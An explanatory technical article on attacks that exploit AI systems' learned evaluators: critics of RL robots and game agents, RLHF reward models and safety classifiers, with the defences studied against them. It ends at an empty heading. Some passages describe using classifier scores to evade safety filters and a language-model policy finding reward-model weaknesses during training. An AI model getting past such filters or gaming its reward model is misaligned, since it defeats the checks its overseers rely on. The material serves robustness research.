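# Attacks that use an AI system's own learned value estimates

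## Critics, reward models and safety classifiers, and who can see them

A learned evaluator is a part of an AI system trained on data to give scores. It may score a robot's position, a move in a board game or the text of a chatbot's answer. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, uses such scores to tell good behaviour from bad, and companies that run chatbots add evaluators to catch harmful requests. The scores therefore contain information about where a system does badly, and someone who can obtain them may be able to use them to search for inputs that make the system fail. Researchers have tried this against simulated robots, Go programs, and the reward models and filters that surround language models. The evaluator made the search much quicker in some cases, but in others its scores were wrong on exactly the inputs where the system failed.

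### Value functions and critics

An agent acts in steps. At step $t$ it is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot, its position, speed and surroundings), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the action served the task. The *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the part of the agent that chooses actions; it assigns a probability to every action in every state. Training aims for the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey, give the standard definitions of the two value functions:

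$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_k \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_k \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

$V$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows its policy. $Q$ is the expected reward if the agent first takes action $a$, whether or not the policy favours it, and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of the action, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is how much better it is than what the agent does on average in that state.

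Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route past a staircase or a long route around it. On the short route it arrives on time nine times in ten (reward 10) and otherwise falls (reward −20). On the long route it always arrives late (reward 5). Then $Q$ is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 for the short route and 5 for the long one. A policy that takes the short route three times in four has $V$ = 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.5, so the short route has an advantage of +0.5 and the long one −1.5. Training should make the robot take the short route more often.

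Nobody can compute these expectations exactly for a real robot. A *critic* is a network that learns to estimate them while the policy learns to act. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a common training method, known as PPO. The agent runs its current policy for a while and records what happens. For every recorded state, the training program compares the critic's estimate $\hat V(s_t)$ with a target based on the rewards that followed, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error. It also uses the critic to estimate the advantage of each action, then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. PPO's own contribution is a clip that removes the incentive for large changes. With the usual setting, moving an action's probability more than 20 per cent from its old value in one round brings no further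 improvement in the training objective.

The simplest estimate of the advantage needs only one step of experience:

$$\hat A_t = r_t+\gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

This is the reward just received, plus the critic's estimate for the new state, minus its estimate for the old one. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the estimate is right on average if the critic is right. If the critic is wrong, the estimate is biased, and bias can lead training to a poor solution no matter how much data the developer gathers. So developers have a strong reason to make the critic accurate on the states that the policy visits. They have much less reason to care about other states, which the squared error leaves out. On a state unlike its training data (an *off-distribution* state), the critic still outputs a number,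 with nothing to mark it as a guess.

A *safety critic* works in the same way but estimates expected future harm, such as collisions, instead of reward. In many systems the critic is not used after training, because the policy alone picks the actions. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is an exception. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes its network as having a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. The program uses both to search ahead while it plays.

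### Reward models and RLHF

A language model can be a policy too. As *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and any reward arrives only when the answer is complete. No formula measures whether an answer is helpful, so the reward comes from another network, the *reward model*, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer.

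*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, gives the details. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking supplied pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model gives a single number $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

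$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible (it minimises $-\log$ of this probability, averaged over the pairs). Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by two has about an 88 per cent chance. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 17 is meaningless without the scores of other answers. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by the labelers who supplied their training data, and 69.6 per cent of choices by other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so the models probably had little room to improve on the kinds of answers they were trained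 on.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. For each answer it maximises

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. An answer that the new model gives ten times as often as the old one loses $2.3\beta$ points. The reason for this *KL penalty* lies in the reward model's training data. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from earlier models trained on human demonstrations, and a policy that drifts far from those may come upon answers that score well and are bad, which is reward over-optimisation. (The same logarithm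 also reveals an aligned model's *implicit reward*, the reward it behaves as if it were maximising.)

With PPO, this training needs a critic as well as a reward model. The InstructGPT critic began as a copy of the reward model, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) starts its critic in the same way. That paper describes the critic as, in effect, a reward model for every token, since it predicts from a partial answer the score that the whole answer will get. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tested critics on mathematical reasoning, the critics barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Their method replaces the critic by having the language model finish the answer several times from the point in question and using the average result as the estimate of $V$. Anyone who can run the model from an arbitrary point and score the finished answers could do the same, so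 withholding the critic does not stop others from estimating the value function.

A critic also takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It samples a group of answers to one question and scores them all. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. In the basic version, every token of an answer shares the same advantage. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out that the group's average cannot adapt to particular states or assign credit within an episode.

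GRPO drops the critic but still needs scores, which a reward model supplied in the original work. A rule-based checker can replace the reward model where answers are verifiable, as in mathematics. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, a learned reward model is used in place of the rule (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*).

A *safety classifier* has the simpler task of labeling a user's message or a model's answer as allowed or harmful. It typically computes a score and compares it with a threshold, and the surrounding software can then block anything labeled harmful. Such a filter is hard to detect from outside, because a refusal might come from the filter or from the language model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot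 study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

### What an attacker can do with a score

The most direct way to attack with an evaluator is to search for inputs that lower its score. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes the standard version for robot control. The attacker can slightly falsify the robot's sensor readings and looks for the false reading $\hat s$ that does the most damage in the true state $s_0$, measured by how low it makes $Q(s_0,\pi(\hat s))$, the critic's estimate for the action the robot takes in response. The attacker computes which small change to the reading lowers this estimate fastest, makes it, and repeats, keeping the reading within the plausible range.

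A critic that estimates only $V$ is much less useful for this purpose, because $V(\hat s)$ is the value of being in the false state, not the state the robot is actually in. For example, a false reading that places the delivery robot at the edge of the stairs has a low $V$, but it may only make the robot turn round.

An attacker can also use the score as extra information while learning to win. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a fixed opponent in a football game and let some of them see the opponent's value estimate at every step. When one side's gain is the other's loss, $V_{\text{attacker}}\approx -V_{\text{opponent}}$, so the attacker starts with an approximation of its own value, which it would otherwise have to learn from many games. This works only if the opponent has a critic.

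Attackers often target reward models and safety classifiers themselves, trying to get a good score for a bad input. Zhang and colleagues searched using only the scores and found obvious gibberish that leading reward models rated above answers from GPT-5.

### Who can see the scores

How far any of this can go depends on access.

| Level of access | What the searcher has | What a search can do with it |
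|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's ordinary behaviour | Try inputs and watch what happens |
| Score | The evaluator's number as well | Tell whether a change helped, even if the behaviour stayed the same |
| Gray-box | The ability to run the system's networks on any input, without seeing the weights | Work out in advance how the system would respond |
| White-box | Weights, gradients or internal activations | Compute directly which change moves the score most |

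Authors use the term "gray-box" differently. The sense used here comes from Wang and colleagues, whose attackers could run KataGo's network on any board position. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, applies the term to anything between full knowledge and almost none. It also counts attacks that use scores as black-box attacks, but separates them from "decision-based" attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. This distinction matters for safety classifiers because an attacker who sees the score can track every step towards the threshold, whereas the label changes only when the input crosses it. Hiding the score is still a limited defence, because according to NIST, recent black-box techniques can evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under a thousand.

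Outsiders can see only what the deployed product exposes, which usually doesn't include the critic. After PPO training, most developers deploy only the policy, and *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that they either don't save the critic or don't release it. Open-source systems such as KataGo are an exception.

Developers can give their own testers access to all of these components for *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its failures. Casper and colleagues argue that attacks on a system's internals favour the defender, because developers can generally see inside their models and attackers generally cannot. The argument seems right as long as the components stay private, and it assumes that the developer has kept the critic.

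The third searcher is the policy under training. It produces answers, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well, so it searches for high scores even if nobody intends an attack. The number of queries is enormous. The *DeepSeekMath* training sampled 64 answers to each question from a set of about 144,000, so one pass over the set would produce about nine million scored answers. If the reward model has a weakness the policy can reach, a search on that scale has a good chance of finding it. The KL penalty works by limiting which weaknesses the policy can reach.

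### Where the scores are wrong

Suppose the delivery robot and its critic have trained only on dry floors. On a wet floor the robot falls half the time on the short route, so the true $Q$ is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, but the critic may still output a value near 7. A tester who searches for failures by looking for low scores will therefore miss the wet floor. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* lists a similar problem among the drawbacks of critic-guided attacks. If the critic has learned $Q$ poorly, the attack has no correct direction to follow and fails.

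An evaluator can help a search for failures in the policy only where its estimates are right, and many failures lie where they are wrong. This is partly because the critic and the policy learn from the same episodes, so situations missing from the policy's training tend to be missing from the critic's too. If a tester follows the critic and finds no failures, the robot may be safe or the critic may share its blind spot, and the tester can't tell which from the critic's scores alone. When the evaluator is itself the target, the attacker is looking for its errors, and a search for high scores will tend to find them.

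## Robots and game agents attacked through their critics

The first critic-guided attacks targeted video-game agents and simulated robots. The attacker usually falsifies what the agent observes, such as a screen image or a robot's sensor readings, changing each value by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists such changes among the most studied attacks on reinforcement learning agents.

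### Choosing the false observation

An attack of this kind does not strictly need a critic. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) fooled Atari agents with a method borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the probability of the agent's preferred action, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that making the best action less likely does not make the worst one more likely. The agent may simply take its second choice and lose very little. They proposed to aim for the action with the lowest $Q$ instead. For an agent with a short list of possible actions, the attack has four steps:

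1. Use the critic to compute $Q(s,a)$ for every action in the true state $s$, and note the action with the lowest value.
2. Compute which small change to the observation raises the probability of that action fastest.
3. Try changes of several sizes in that direction. For each, work out which action the agent would take and look up its $Q$ in the true state.
4. Show the agent the observation that led to the lowest $Q$.

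Pattanaik and colleagues tested this on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The full method did the most damage. A cruder version, which draws random noise and uses the critic only to pick the worst candidate, came second, ahead of both the classifier-style attack and a version that followed the gradient without checking candidates. Checking candidates against $Q$ therefore seems to account for much of the advantage. The results are curves of normalised reward on two small tasks, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

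A small example shows why the attacker must look up $Q$ in the true state. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a corridor that carts use. Its policy is to cross if its sensor puts the next cart at least 10 metres away, and otherwise to wait. A cart is 9 metres away, and the attacker can shift the reading by up to 2 metres. In the true state, crossing has a $Q$ of −5, because the robot is equally likely to arrive on time (reward 10) or collide (reward −20). Waiting has a $Q$ of 5, because the robot will certainly be late (reward 5). The attacker therefore raises the reading to 11 metres, which makes the robot cross and lowers its expected reward by 10.

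Now suppose the attacker minimises $Q(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))$, looking up $Q$ in the false state. If the cart were really 11 metres away, the robot would get across nine times in ten, so crossing would be worth 7. Readings below 10 metres make the robot wait, which is worth 5. The attacker will therefore choose a reading below 10 metres, and the robot will wait, which is what it should do anyway. The standard attack minimises $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$ instead, because the policy acts on the false reading but the consequences depend on where the cart really is.

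The distinction matters in practice when actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints. There is then no list of actions to go through, and the attacker follows the gradient of $Q$ through the policy back to the observation. Pattanaik and colleagues used

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial s}+\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \pi}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

The first term measures how $Q$ would change if the state changed, but the attack leaves the state unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* drops that term and reports that the corrected attack succeeds more often. The mistake weakened Pattanaik and colleagues' attack less than it could have, because they still made their final check in the true state.

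### When an attack is worth making

Every false observation is a chance for someone to notice, so an attacker may want to intervene rarely. The critic can help with that too. Here are three moments in the corridor:

| Moment | $Q$ of crossing | $Q$ of waiting | Effect of the best false reading | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cart, 9 m away | −5 | 5 | The robot crosses | 10 |
| Trolley that can brake in time, 9 m away | 4 | 5 | The robot crosses | 1 |
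| Heavy cart, 30 m away | 10 | 5 | None: every permitted reading is far above 10 m | 0 |

An attacker who knows only the policy can't tell the first two moments apart, because the robot switches from waiting to crossing in both. The gap between the two $Q$-values shows that only the first is worth the risk.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested a simpler timing rule on an agent that played the Atari game Pong. They chose the false pixels from the policy alone and used the critic only to decide when to show them. They falsified a frame if the critic's $V$ for the original frame was above 1.4. High values tend to come just before the agent scores, so the rule disrupts the agent at crucial moments. The rule was very effective with about 120 falsified frames per episode, while falsifying every tenth frame regardless of value, or about 125 per episode,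 did much less damage.

This is good evidence that timing matters in Pong, but $V$ is a rough guide to it. $V$ measures how much reward the agent can expect, while the attacker needs to know how much depends on the next action. In the corridor, the three moments have values of 5, 5 and 10, so a threshold on $V$ would pick the third, when no false reading works. Kos and Song also found that, without any critic, computing a new change every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. This saves computing time, but the attacker still falsifies every frame, so the attack is no harder to detect.

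### A critic of the attacker's own

The agent's critic may be a poor guide, or estimate only $V$, as with PPO. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* therefore introduces an attack called Robust Sarsa, which ignores the agent's critic and trains a new one. The policy is fixed by this stage, so the attacker can let the agent run and record each state, action, reward, next state and next action (the initials spell "Sarsa"). The attacker then fits a $Q$ network by minimising

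$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

The first sum is the usual squared error for a critic, with the reward plus the value of the next step as the target. The second sum smooths the critic by penalising the largest difference in $Q$ between the action the agent took and any action in $B(a_i)$, the set of actions close to it.

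Smoothing matters because the attacker follows the slope of $Q$ around the agent's normal action. A neural network's estimate of $Q$ can have sharp dips there that don't correspond to anything real. An attacker led into one of these dips picks an action that the critic scores badly but that doesn't harm the robot.

The experiments used simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a whole body. The table gives the average return of ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes, and a lower return means a stronger attack.

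| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Agent's own critic | Policy only | New critic, no smoothing | New critic, smoothed (Robust Sarsa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 1505 | 2757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 4469 | 2225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 1140 | 716 | 1036 |

On Walker2d and Humanoid, the agent's own critic was about as useful as random noise. Smoothing the new critic made the attack much stronger on Hopper and Walker2d, but on Humanoid the unsmoothed critic did more damage. Results were similarly mixed for agents trained with DDPG, whose critic does estimate $Q$. An agent balancing an inverted pendulum kept its full return of 1000 when the attacker used an unsmoothed critic, but its return fell to 92 with a smoothed one. On Walker2d, the two attacks were equally strong. The attackers also tried several values of $\lambda$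 and kept the most damaging one, which favours the smoothed version a little but is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as Hopper's.

The table is less fair to the agent's own critic than it looks. PPO's critic estimates only $V$, so the attacker had to look for observations with a low $V$, which is the wrong target. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, provide a better comparison. They attacked agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without ever trying anything out, and whose critics do estimate $Q$. Their attacker could also train a new, smoothed critic from 10,000 recorded steps of the agent at work. On a walking task, where 100 is an expert's score, the results depended on the training method:

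| Training method | No attack | Policy only | Agent's own critic | New smoothed critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73 | 70 | 44 | 48 |
| CQL | 56 | 43 | 37 | 14 |
| BCQ | 50 | 42 | 17 | 16 |

The new critic made a big difference only against CQL, likely because CQL lowers its critic's values for actions missing from the data. This keeps the agent from relying on untested actions, but a low value may then mean only that an action is unfamiliar. Against TD3+BC, the agent's own critic guided the attack slightly better. Across three tasks, TD3+BC agents fell from a score of 0.87 to 0.71 under random noise, 0.53 under the policy-only attack, 0.37 with their own critic and 0.32 with the new one.

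A $Q$ critic is very useful to an attacker, but keeping the agent's critic secret does little to protect the agent, because anyone who can run the agent for 10,000 steps and see its rewards can train another critic. The attacker still needs the policy's weights to backpropagate the gradient to the observation.

Attacks that use only the policy search for the false observation that changes the agent's behaviour most, measured by the KL divergence between its normal and misled choice of actions. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) proves that, if the policy is optimal, a closely related attack finds the same false observations as an attack using the critic would. Trained policies are not optimal, and the two kinds of attack can differ widely in strength. On Walker2d, the policy-only attack barely slowed the robot, while the critic-based Robust Sarsa attack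 removed four fifths of its return. On Humanoid, the two attacks were almost equally effective.

Even a perfect $Q$ is a limited guide for an attacker who falsifies every observation. It gives the value of one bad action assuming the agent behaves normally afterwards, but the attacker will mislead the agent again at the next step, so a mildly bad action now may lead to a much worse outcome later. For a fixed agent, finding the best sequence of false observations is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are the observations it shows and its reward is whatever the agent loses. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) treats every false observation as a change to the agent's policy and looks for the worst policy the attacker can induce. *CIVA* (2026), which is about critic-based attacks on agents that learn a model of their surroundings from images, describes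 an attack of this type called PA-AD. The attacker trains with PPO or a similar method on the victim's reward with the sign reversed. It needs no access to the victim's critic, but it has to play many episodes against the victim.

### Training against the attacks

The obvious defence is to attack the agent while it learns. Pattanaik and colleagues gave trained agents further training with false observations. The agents then coped better with changes to their bodies and surroundings, such as a longer pole on the cart. Agents controlling Hopper and Half-Cheetah, a running robot, showed similar gains. The comparison agents had the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the improvement. But these tests changed the physics, so they don't show whether the agents had learned to resist false observations.

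*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* tested that directly, with bad results. A PPO agent that trained on Hopper with half its steps under attack reached a return of 174 even when nobody was attacking it, compared with 3168 for an ordinary agent. On Walker2d its return was negative. A more successful defence adds a penalty to the training objective whenever a small change in the observation would change the agent's choice of actions. The idea comes from a bound in the same paper: the most an attacker can cost the agent is proportional to the largest change in its action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause. One version of this defence gave the following returns, where "strongest attack" is the most damaging of the five that the experimenters tried:

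| Robot | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, strongest attack | Defended agent, no attack | Defended agent, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 734 | 3523 | 1403 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 914 | 4912 | 2468 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 884 | 6624 | 6074 |

The defended agents unexpectedly did better even without an attack, but this can't be relied on. The paper constructs a three-state world in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing once an attacker can swap what it sees, while a policy that acts at random still earns half the maximum. The attacker exploits the same reliance on observations that makes an agent good at its task.

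Offline agents gained less. Nguyen and colleagues tried two penalties, one that steadies the policy under small changes and one that steadies the critic. Averaged over tasks and attacks, the first raised the score from 0.53 to 0.57 and the second to 0.55. They describe the larger gain as 11 per cent, though those figures give about 8. Training took 3.1 hours without a penalty, 4.6 with the first and 5.6 with the second. The gains may have been small because an offline agent cannot practise in the situations where the attack sends it.

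Critics can also be part of the defence. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier method, WocaR-RL, that trains a second critic to estimate the value of an action if the worst permitted attack follows. The agent learns from a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case estimates, without extra practice. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength of attacks as training proceeds and compares the result with agents trained at a constant or random strength. Its attack on a Half-Cheetah agent passes gradients from the critic through the policy to the observation. The critic learns from true observations while the policy receives false ones, in keeping with the rule about the true state.

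### Changing the world instead of the observation

A critic that estimates only $V$ is the wrong tool for falsifying observations, but it is the right one for an attacker who can change the state itself. If the cart really moves closer, the value of the new state is exactly what the attacker wants to know. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this to make training harder. At each step they computed the gradient of $V$ with respect to the agent's observation $x$, took a step of length $\varepsilon$ downhill,

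$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x V(x)\rVert},$$

and set the simulator to the situation that $x'$ describes.

The main test was a simulated four-lane motorway. The agent had to drive fast without crashing while the attack shifted the positions and speeds of the cars around it. Agents trained this way in light traffic did at least as well in dense traffic as agents that had trained in it. In FlappyBird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between obstacles, agents trained with the method beat all others at the narrowest gap, including those that had practised on it. The method also beat training against a second agent that learns to cause trouble. The critic already estimates which situations are difficult, so the method doesn't need to train an opponent to find them.

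The size of $\varepsilon$ mattered a great deal. Schott and colleagues seem to have chosen it by comparing results in dense traffic, which the agents were not supposed to have encountered, so a developer without access to the real conditions might get worse results. The method also needs a simulator whose state the developer can set at will.

The same study also used the critic to guide an attack that changed only the agent's observations, and training against that attack did not help. The agent saw a dangerous scene when the real one was safe, so it learned to treat signs of danger as harmless. The failed PPO defence on Hopper used the same kind of false observation, one with a low $V$, and may have failed for the same reason. Attacks guided by the critic did more damage than attacks guided by the policy when the attacker changed the world, but less when the attacker changed only the observations.

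Some agents carry a world model, a learned simulation of their surroundings. They keep a running internal estimate of the state, so one false observation can mislead them for many steps. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of robustness tests for such agents, includes an attack that lowers the value the critic predicts from this estimate. In the Dreamer family of agents, the critic also scores the imagined futures from which the agent learns, so a corrupted value can distort learning. Once learning has stopped and only the policy acts, the objection to $V$ applies again.

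### Attacks through a safety critic

All these attacks try to reduce the agent's reward. For a robot among people that may be the wrong measure, because a robot that stands still earns nothing and hurts nobody. Safe reinforcement learning keeps harm in a separate account. At each step the agent receives a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, such as 1 for leaving the permitted area, and training looks for

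$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\kappa,$$

where $V_r$ is the expected total reward, $V_c$ the expected total cost and $\kappa$ the limit. The attacker can then use two critics, $Q_r$ for reward and the safety critic $Q_c$ for cost.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares two attacks that use a safe agent's critics, $Q_c$ for cost and $Q_r$ for reward. The maximum-cost attack picks the false observation that leads to the action with the highest $Q_c$ in the true state, and the maximum-reward attack picks the one that leads to the highest $Q_r$. Raising the reward can also make the agent unsafe, because a perfectly trained safe agent already earns the highest reward possible within the cost limit, so any behaviour that earns more must break the limit. Liu and colleagues call such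 behaviour "tempting". For a car rewarded for speed but subject to a speed limit, driving too fast is tempting behaviour in this sense.

They also show that the best safe policy has no margin below the cost limit. Suppose average cost may not exceed 10, a safe policy has a cost of 6 and a reward of 100, and a reckless policy has a cost of 26 and a reward of 150. An agent that behaves recklessly in one episode out of five has an average cost of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 26 = 10, which is still allowed, and an average reward of 110. Whenever a safe policy is below the limit and a tempting policy (one that earns more by exceeding the limit) exists, some mixture of the two earns more than the safe one. The best safe policy therefore lies exactly on the limit, where a small push is enough to cross it.

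The experiments used simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for speed but must stay below a speed limit and between two boundaries. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving around a circle larger than the area where it may go. Each table cell lists reward, then cost.

| Task | No attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
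| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

The maximum-reward attack doesn't use the safety critic, yet it caused about as much cost as the other attack, or more, in every task except Drone-Circle. One reason may be that a well-trained safe agent rarely breaks the rules, so a safety critic trained on its behaviour has few violations to learn from, while the reward critic has plenty of data on what earns reward.

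In four of the six tasks, the reward also rose under this attack, so an operator who watched only the reward would think the robot was performing well. In the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the reward fell sharply, which would reveal the attack. An operator who counted violations would see them rise from almost none to dozens or more.

The standard policy-only attack did poorly here. It reduced the reward, but a robot that performs badly may stay away from danger. Liu and colleagues improved the attack with a timing rule like Kos and Song's, attacking only when the expected future cost $V_c$ is above a threshold. The cost rose to only 3.7 in Car-Run but reached 29 in Drone-Circle, more than with either of the new attacks, while the reward fell only to 635. In Drone-Circle, timing the attack for when the robot was near danger worked better than searching directly for the worst action.

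How much harm can one false observation do? Liu and colleagues prove that it raises the expected cost from a state by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in the observation, $\epsilon$ is the size of the change, $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, and $p_s$ is the highest chance that any action leads directly to an unsafe state. A developer can lower the bound by making the policy smoother or by keeping the robot further from danger.

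Liu and colleagues adapted the smoothness penalty that had protected Hopper and Humanoid, but it was not enough on its own. On Ant-Run, agents trained with the penalty still incurred a cost of 123 under the maximum-reward attack, about the same as undefended agents. Training under the two new attacks worked much better. On Car-Run, agents trained against the maximum-cost attack incurred almost no cost under either attack, and their reward without an attack fell from 561 to 506. That reward fell more on Car-Circle, from 447 to 270, and on Drone-Circle, from 707 to 310.

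These defended agents also show that a higher reward is not always dangerous. When the Car-Run agents trained against the maximum-cost attack faced the maximum-reward attack, their reward rose from 506 to 549 while their cost stayed at 0.02. They had become so cautious that the attacker could make them drive faster without pushing them over the limit.

In theory, an agent that stays within the cost limit under the worst possible maximum-cost attack is safe against every attack of the same size. The attack in these experiments only approximates that worst case, because it relies on a learned critic and considers one step at a time. The low costs therefore show only that the agents resist these particular attacks. An attacker with a better critic, or one who trains over whole episodes, might still push the cost over the limit.

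## Finding rare failures with learned failure predictors

The attackers in the robot experiments had to falsify a sensor or move a car, but a developer testing an agent before release usually wants to know in which ordinary situations it fails without interference, and how often. The standard method is to run the agent in random situations and count the failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how poorly this works when failures are rare.

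If an agent fails with probability $p$ per trial, the chance that $n$ random trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$. One agent, which had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, fell about once in 110,000 trials. It would get through 10,000 random trials without a fall 91 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 trials, more than the agent's whole training took.

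### Learning from the agent's earlier failures

Some starting conditions are much harder than others, and a tester who knew which ones could skip most trials. To find them, Uesato and colleagues train a *failure predictor*, a network $f(x)$ that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from starting condition $x$, such as the shape of a track or the humanoid's initial pose. This amounts to a safety critic for the start of an episode that scores failure as 1 and everything else as 0.

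The predictor needs examples of failure, but the finished agent rarely fails. Earlier versions of the agent failed often, and the training program can record where. The predictor learns from these records. Its inputs also include the stage of training and, if training added random noise to the agent's actions, the amount of noise. Uesato and colleagues leave out the start of training, when the agent fails very frequently.

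To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 random poses), runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table shows the expected number of trials before the first failure for the median of five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying failures from training | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No better than random | 5 |
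| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The saving in time was smaller because the predictor itself takes time to train, but finding a fall still took a little over an hour instead of 77 hours. Replaying old failures takes little compute, but an agent can learn to handle the exact situations in which it once failed and keep the underlying weakness. One humanoid agent passed every replay of its old failures.

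At best, every trial a predictor selects ends in failure, so it can reduce the number of trials needed to find a failure by at most a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the failure rate under random testing. The enormous reduction for the humanoid was possible only because it fell so rarely. *Value Probes* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, using a value estimate read from the model's activations to decide which test conversations to continue.

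### Estimating the failure rate

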